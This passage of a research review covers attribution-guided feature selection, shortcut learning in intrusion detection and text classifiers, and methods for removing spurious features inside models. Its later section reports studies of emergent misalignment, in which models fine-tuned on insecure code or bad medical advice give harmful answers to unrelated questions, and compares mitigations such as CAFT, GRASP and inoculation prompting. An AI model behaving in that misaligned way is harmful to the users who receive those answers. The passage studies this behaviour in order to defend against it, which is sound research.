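*A Lightweight IDS for Early APT Detection* (2025) adds features one at a time in order of their SHAP ranking and stops at four out of 77, with an F1 score of 98%. *Explainable AI for Enhancing IDS Against Advanced Persistent Kill Chain* (2025) keeps 12 features and reports an F1 score of 0.94, higher than with conventional selection methods.

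Arreche, Guntur and Abdallah (2024), in *XAI-based Feature Selection for Improved Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran a much larger comparison. They used two datasets of normal traffic and attacks: CICIDS-2017, with 78 features and six kinds of attack, and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, with 29 features and two kinds of attack. They trained seven types of model, ranked the features by SHAP, combined the rankings in several ways and retrained the models on the top $k$ features, with $k$ set to 5, 10 or 15. These are the results on CICIDS-2017 with all features and with ten.

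| Records classified correctly | All 78 features | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| LightGBM | 93.6% | 55.2% |
| Support vector machine | 86.6% | 75.0% |
| Deep neural network | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| AdaBoost | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.1% | 15.8% |

The table uses the published F1 scores. They equal precision and recall in every row, which happens when F1 is computed over all records together. F1 computed this way is the share of records classified correctly. The paper's separate accuracy figures are much higher (75.0% for AdaBoost with all features). They appear to average accuracy over seven yes-or-no questions, one per class, and for any record the correct answer to most of these is no, which is easy to predict.

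Ten features were enough for the two best models, but LightGBM and the support vector machine got much worse. Arreche and colleagues write that the support vector machine improved, but their table contradicts this. The results also depended heavily on how the features were ranked. With ten features, the multi-layer perceptron reached 98.8% and LightGBM 94.0%, each with its best of nine rankings. LightGBM's best ranking came from a chi-square test, which uses no attribution.

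None of these scores measures performance on a second network, because Arreche and colleagues never trained on one dataset and tested on the other. They split each dataset at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Even this held-out test may have been too easy. They copied records from rare classes until all classes were equally common, and the paper describes this step before the split. If they did it in that order, identical records ended up in both training and test data. CICIDS-2017 has only about 30 records of one attack, infiltration, so nearly every test record of that class would also have appeared in the training data.

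Destination port ranked first by SHAP for CICIDS-2017 overall and for six of the seven traffic classes. Arreche and colleagues acknowledge that this feature may be biased, but argue that the other features offset the bias. They may not, since the model in the earlier example used both S and B and still followed the shortcut B every time.

### Shared credit and missing features

Averaged SHAP values can mislead selection even on a single network, because correlated features share credit. Suppose one signal agrees with the label 90% of the time and appears in three identical columns, while an independent signal agrees 75% of the time. If the model divides the first signal's weight equally among its copies, each copy gets

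$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 0.73, \qquad\text{against}\qquad \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10$$

for the second signal. Someone who keeps only the top feature gets a detector that is right 75% of the time, although any one of the three copies would have given 90%.

Correlated features can also displace others from the top of a ranking. Six of the top eight features for CICIDS-2017 describe the size of packets or the amount of data sent. They include both the standard deviation of packet length and its square, the variance.

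Importance also describes the model trained on every feature, not one retrained on only the features that remain. For example, in *A Scalable Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Vehicles* (2025), which ranked features with a random forest rather than SHAP, one classifier needed the top 45 features to reach 100% accuracy when the researchers added them in order. The top 17 plus the 45th did just as well, so the 27 features in between were unnecessary.

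Averaging relevance over samples is a problem here, as with EEG electrodes. Botnet traffic makes up 0.071% of CICIDS-2017, so a feature with relevance 1 on those records and 0 on all others has an average relevance of about 0.0007. It would probably not be selected unless the classes were balanced first.

### The same features on four networks

Rankings from different networks are comparable only if the datasets have the same columns. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, compared two standard sets of flow features on three datasets and found that detection was better with the set based on NetFlow, a common format for flow records. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used four datasets in that format, each with 43 features.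 They trained four types of supervised model on each dataset and tested them on the other three. On average, F1 was 56 points lower on those three than on the training network.

The results depended strongly on the direction of transfer. A tree-based model trained on UNSW-NB15 scored 94.8% on BoT-IoT, while the same type of model trained on BoT-IoT scored 4.9% on UNSW-NB15. Layeghy and Portmann attribute this to simple rules that happen to work in one direction, but the mix of traffic also matters. Attacks make up 99.6% of BoT-IoT and 4.0% of UNSW-NB15, so a detector that flagged every flow would outperform both models, scoring 99.8% on BoT-IoT and 7.7% on UNSW-NB15.

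SHAP values showed that features affected predictions differently on the two datasets. For a neural network trained on BoT-IoT, protocol was the most important feature on BoT-IoT but only the fifth on UNSW-NB15, where flow duration came first. The tree-based models relied almost entirely on MAX_TTL, the highest "time to live" among a flow's packets. The sender's operating system sets this number and each router on the way lowers it by one, so it can reveal which machine sent a packet. In the model trained on UNSW-NB15, high MAX_TTL values pushed predictions towards an attack and low values towards normal traffic on both datasets. When the model trained on BoT-IoT was tested on UNSW-NB15, nearly every value pushed the prediction towards normal traffic.

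Layeghy and Portmann also tested three models trained only on normal traffic. Two had fairly steady SHAP rankings across all 16 pairs of source and target, and lost 17 to 18 points on new networks. The third had unsteady rankings and lost 50 points. This fits the idea that models with more consistent attributions generalise better, but the two steady models were variants of the same method, so the test compares only two methods.

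A feature can stay important on a new network without being useful there. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang removed addresses, ports and timestamps, then tested models across four datasets from networks of connected devices. Accuracy on new networks was typically around 50%, with many false alarms. Connection state, which records how far a connection got, was more important on new networks than on the training network, and they conclude that it generalises well. But when a model fails on a new network, its most important feature may be causing the errors.

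### Destination port at any resolution

If exact port numbers are the problem, one remedy is to group them into broad categories. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, used four: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151. Together with protocol and four connection flags, these categories gave 16 features that they could apply to three industrial or device networks. They trained four small models on one network and tested them on the other two.

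The four models had an F1 of 0.97 on the training network, 0.18 to 0.28 on the second network and 0.09 to 0.13 on the third. Flagging every record as an attack would have scored 0.19 on the second network and 0.14 on the third, where all four models did worse.

In both of the models that Hakim and colleagues explained, the five features with the highest SHAP values were all port categories. The decision tree relied most on "no destination port", which described 40.5% of attack records in the source data but only 0.42% and 0.09% in the two target datasets. They conclude that the models still used ports as a shortcut after the ports were grouped into coarser categories.

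They did not retrain the models without any port features, though, so it is unclear how much of the drop the ports explain. The third dataset also lacked the connection flags, so they filled those in with zeros. Dropping ports is not enough by itself, since Guerra-Manzanares and Huang did so and still got poor results. Labelled records from the second network helped only some models. With 14,805 of them, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but one of the neural networks never improved.

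*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares models with and without ports, on packet captures kept out of training. Removing only the identifiers of individual machines barely changed LightGBM's F1, from 88.4% to 88.1%. Keeping only features that describe a flow's behaviour, with no ports or protocol fields, raised it to 92.6%. All four models improved, but scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. With timestamps, the score was 99.3%, perhaps because the attacks took place at set times. Selecting features by held-out accuracy would therefore keep the timestamps, even though they are unlikely to help on another network.

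Language models can also depend on ports. In *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models*, Biswas, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on CICIDS-2017 flows written out as text. Using integrated gradients, they found that RoBERTa recognised normal traffic mainly by destination port, while DeBERTa relied a little on each of many features. They suggest that DeBERTa may generalise better, but they tested both models only on CICIDS-2017.

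Excluding all port features would go too far, because port scanning, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which respond, is by definition a pattern in ports. In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), source and destination port alone gave an F1 of 0.9997 for detecting scans in one dataset, but only 0.39 when the model also had to tell other attacks apart. The number of different ports a machine contacts should remain a sign of scanning on any network, whereas a particular port number may reflect only how someone set up the testbed.

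### Explanations from impossible traffic

SHAP hides a feature by filling in values from other records, which can produce records of traffic that cannot exist. A record might combine UDP with flags that only TCP has, or have a maximum packet length below the mean packet length. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, prove that if an explanation method queries only valid records, it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all valid records. Without that restriction, two such models can get different explanations.

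Researchers built versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT that take protocol rules into account, and compared them with the standard versions on four datasets. In six of 12 tests, standard LIME chose the same top features in every run. With the rules, the average overlap between runs in those six tests was 0.575, so the perfect repeatability had depended on how LIME generated its altered records. In five of the 12 tests, the correlation between a feature's relevance and the effect of replacing it changed sign.

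The rules made different explanations agree somewhat more, raising the average rank correlation from 0.22 to 0.37. At that level, two analysts could still select quite different features from the same data. Such an audit also can't detect a shortcut like the one in the port 22 example, because 22 is a valid port number. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also used the new SHAP rankings to remove 85% of input columns, which lowered F1 by 0.7 points, but this shows only that the remaining columns are enough on the same kind of traffic.

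### Features that agree across networks

A feature ranking can be very stable within a dataset without helping a model detect new kinds of attack. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between SHAP rankings from different parts of the same dataset. When they left whole families of attack out of training, detection of those attacks could fall to zero while overall F1 stayed above 0.998.

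A stricter method would be to train a detector on each of several source networks and keep only the features that matter on every network, much as He and colleagues kept EEG channels that mattered in all 14 people. None of these intrusion studies selects features this way, so it is unknown whether it would help here.

Such a rule would have to compare the direction of a feature's effect as well as its rank. In the example with S and B, B is right only 10% of the time in the target, so a model trained on labelled target data would give it a weight of $\ln(0.10/0.90) \approx -2.20$. This is still larger in size than the weight of 1.39 for S. Models trained on the source and on the target would both rank B first, so the rule could identify B as unreliable only by its change of sign.

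The source networks would also need to be independent. If every testbed aims its password-guessing attacks at port 22, the port will rank high on every network and always shift the prediction in the same direction. Three of Layeghy and Portmann's four datasets come from the same research group, although each has a different network set-up.

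## Text classifiers and language models

Almost anyone can point to the words that make a film review favourable, whereas few people could say whether the highest "time to live" in a flow of network traffic should matter. A human rationale is the set of words that a person marks as the reason for a label. A text classifier's input features are tokens (words or pieces of words), so researchers can compare its attribution map with a rationale token by token.

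### Training on human rationales

Rationale supervision adds the disagreement between the two to the loss. Let $r_t$ be 1 if the annotator marked token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat r_t$ be the model's relevance for that token, scaled from 0 to 1. With $n$ tokens, one common version is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|\hat r_t - r_t|.$$

Suppose an annotator marks only "wonderful" in "The acting was wonderful", and the model gives the four words relevance 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. The average disagreement is 0.325, and training can lower it by moving relevance from "acting" to "wonderful". Unlike the gradient penalty on planted squares, this loss also sets a target for relevant features, which Ross and colleagues had avoided doing.

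In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined how well this works under distribution shift. They trained a model on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews (Movies). They also trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentence pairs from e-SNLI for training and from MNLI for testing. The table gives accuracy for the reviews and F1 for the sentence pairs, averaged over three runs.

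| Training | SST (source) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (source) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.2% | 46.2% |
| Gradient times input | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 78.8% | 52.4% |
| Attention weights | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 76.9% | 50.3% |
| Gradient times input, ranking only | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 55.3% |

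The second and third rows show results for the loss above with different attribution methods. The loss hardly changed accuracy on SST but raised accuracy on the other reviews by 1.3 to 6.3 points. Gains on the sentence pairs were also larger on the new collection than on the source.

The loss in the last row only requires marked tokens to rank above unmarked ones. It gave the best result on MNLI but did worse than ordinary training on all three new review collections. Accuracy on SST was about 94% in every row, so it did not indicate that this loss would do worse on the new reviews.

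Joshi and colleagues also found that supervision can take less annotation effort. Marking every word on a general list of sentiment words, without annotating individual reviews, gave 95.8% accuracy on Movies. They estimate that marking 16 rationales, which takes 30 minutes, helps roughly as much as labelling about 615 new reviews, which takes 24 hours. This estimate is hard to trust because there were so few runs, and the ordinary model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, more than the gain from supervision.

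### Maps that agree with people

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the review experiment with the same kind of model and 15 runs per method. This time, attention supervision raised F1 on Movies by 2.1 points, and gradient times input raised it by only 0.1. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs generalising badly.

They also checked whether the models had come to rely on the marked words. Training a model to produce a good attention map might change only that map, so they used a separate attribution method, DecompX, which follows information through all the layers. The agreement score in the table is an AUC, where 50% means that marked words rank no higher than others. The last column averages F1 over Movies, Yelp, Amazon and IMDB, another set of film reviews.

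| Training | Agreement with rationales (DecompX) | F1, SST | F1, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| Attention in the last layer | 57.8% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Attention in all layers | 57.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Attention in the last layer, strict | 56.8% | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| Attention in all layers, strict | 81.3% | 91.1% | 88.1% |

Supervising the last layer raised that layer's agreement with the marked words from 35.6% to 78.6%, but agreement measured with DecompX barely changed. The model could lower the explanation loss in the last layer and still use other words in the layers below. In the strict versions, training had to bring the explanation loss close to its minimum. With attention from all layers, this made the model rely on the marked words, but F1 fell on both SST and the new collections.

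So the modest gains under shift don't seem to come from models relying more on the words people mark. But Ferreira and colleagues tested only sentiment, where unmarked words may carry much useful evidence.

### When a rationale is good enough

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested whether the rationales contain what a model needs. They gave a trained classifier based on BERT, an early language model, only the marked words. Accuracy rose from 68.1% with the full text to 73.9% on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task. It fell from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER, a fact-checking task, and from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI.

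This test can underestimate or overestimate a rationale. It underestimates one if the model handles shortened text badly. Training the model on shortened text as well fixes that, but accuracy on e-SNLI then rises to nearly 100%, probably because the annotators' instructions depended on the label. The words they selected can therefore reveal the label, much as the masks for the correct class did with photographs.

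Carton and colleagues found that removing words from rationales did more harm than adding irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, rationales beat the full text until about 40% of their words had been removed, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On the other two tasks, a rationale needed more than 90% of its words to be useful. A model that predicts rationales should therefore err towards marking too many words.

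The improved methods penalised missed words more heavily, marked whole sentences, and tagged words as important or unimportant without hiding any. The table compares the best combination for each task with a standard method that hides every word outside the predicted rationale.

| Accuracy | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Standard supervision | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
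| Best combination | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Standard supervision lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The best combination helped most on MultiRC, where the rationales alone had already given higher accuracy than the full text. Choosing it from 72 variants (36 for e-SNLI) probably inflated the smaller gains. None of these tests involved distribution shift. Ignoring the rationales that led the model to a wrong answer did not help.

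A broader comparison is less encouraging. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, supervised the attention of four small language models on 14 versions of six text tasks. Average scores improved in only six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. The clearest gain under distribution shift was in recognising arguments about topics absent from training, where BERT's F1 rose by a relative 14%, against 1% on familiar topics. The other three models, including the newer ModernBERT, did not improve on the new topics. A model's performance with the rationale alone also did not predict whether supervision would help, so Carton and colleagues' test may not be reliable elsewhere.

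Larger language models can instead learn from rationales written as sentences. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that training on these rationales improved performance on unseen tasks more than training on labels alone, particularly for smaller models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that rationales sometimes lower performance, depending on the task's difficulty. This training uses no attribution map, so it does not show whether the model relies on the reasons it has learned to write.

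### Removing features inside a model

Marking words is also awkward when many words carry the same shortcut. For example, a biography can reveal a person's gender through pronouns, a first name and the mention of a husband, so deleting "she" leaves the other clues in place. A single direction in a language model's activations may represent what these words have in common.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such directions. It rewrites an activation $x$, a long list of numbers, as

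$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $v_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given text. People find these features much easier to interpret than single neurons.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such circuits to repair a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the data indicated whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

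Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's performance depends on each internal feature, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and the words whose probability changes most when the feature is removed.
3. Set the features that seem irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

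The first step found 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
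|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. Human judgement supplied the information that the map and the training data lacked. Choosing features this way gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing them with gender labels. The same approach failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

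The task suits SHIFT because gender is clearly irrelevant to whether a biography describes a nurse. SHIFT also depends on the autoencoder, which left 1% to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained. Researchers have since made the task a standard test of autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that, on a larger Pythia model, a different way of training the autoencoder consistently made spurious features easier to remove without harming the rest.

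### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Removing a feature can also change what a language model learns in the first place. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. A person interprets directions in the model's activations and chooses the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, the method removes the part of each activation $h$ that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

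$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $v$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The model can't lower its loss by using $v$, so it has to learn the task another way.

One test concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause this, but the same code presented as teaching material does not. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with the paper's own method, GRASP, on a model with 32 billion parameters. The model is meant to learn to write insecure code here, so a high figure in the last column is good.

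| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Blocking chosen components worked much better than blocking autoencoder features, but the model learned less of the task. The model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning. Of the increase that ordinary fine-tuning produced, CAFT kept 83% when it blocked components and 88% when it blocked autoencoder features.

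These rates exclude incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues included them, the ordinary model's rate was 59.1% and GRASP's was still zero. They did not report a comparable rate for CAFT.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced misalignment about tenfold on two models, and notes that each new model needs its own autoencoder and someone to interpret the features. Nobody has yet tested CAFT across the much wider range of models in that study, which have from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

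Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT deletes a concept the model may need for the task, when only the new reliance on it is unwanted. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, given by an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. It then starts again from the original model and removes that pattern from every gradient $g$:

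$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

GRASP removes the strongest pattern a model learns during fine-tuning and leaves its earlier knowledge in place. No one has to describe a feature, but the method assumes that the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation procedure makes a similar assumption. GRASP removes the pattern even if it is relevant to the task, so the GRASP paper suggests inspecting it first.

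The results on a smaller model only partly support their objection. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 2.7% of answers to general questions were misaligned. GRASP lowered this to 0.5%, and a CAFT-style block on the direction GRASP found lowered it to 1.3%. But the model with the block followed the medical task better than the GRASP model, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against 2.28, so blocking a direction does not always harm the task.

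An intervention can also become less effective as training continues. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues applied their gradient method to a direction found with labelled answers, misalignment on the insecure-code task was 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. They think the model had learned to represent the unwanted persona along other directions.

Inoculation prompting is a simpler alternative that needs no internal features. It adds an instruction describing the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents it as easier to apply than CAFT because only the prompts change, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence against emergent misalignment. Its known weakness is that the behaviour can return if a prompt includes the instruction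 or a paraphrase of it.

### When the description of a feature is wrong

A person marking words in a text can read what each word means, though they may misjudge its role, as with "denies" in the hospital note. For a model's internal features, someone first has to infer the meaning from examples.

A judge may describe a feature as female pronouns because the texts that activate it most strongly all contain "she". If the feature also responds weakly to "ward" and "patients", deleting it removes evidence about nursing. The opposite mistake is to keep a feature because the judge described it as hospital vocabulary, when it responds mainly to women in hospitals. Retraining can partly make up for the first mistake but may make the second worse, because gender still predicts every label in the training data and the classifier can learn to rely more on any gender information that remains.

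A direction can pass the usual checks and still represent something else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that directions trained to recognise a concept often do so accurately while relying heavily on features that merely occur with it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature can also have exactly the right direction but be inactive when the concept is present, so deleting it would change nothing.

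Both problems are reasons to measure the effect of removal, which Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest as a way around their impossibility theorem for attribution maps. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. If removal lowers the intended output by 0.6 and changes the others by 0.05 on average, the ratio is 12. A ratio near 1 means that removal changes the intended output about as much as it changes the others on average.

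Even a correct description of a feature may not apply to another autoencoder. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of a vision model from different random starting points and paired the features whose directions agreed best. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the model's output as removing its partner in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and number of features. Anyone who retrains an autoencoder therefore has to test the chosen features again, even if the new features have the same directions as the old ones.
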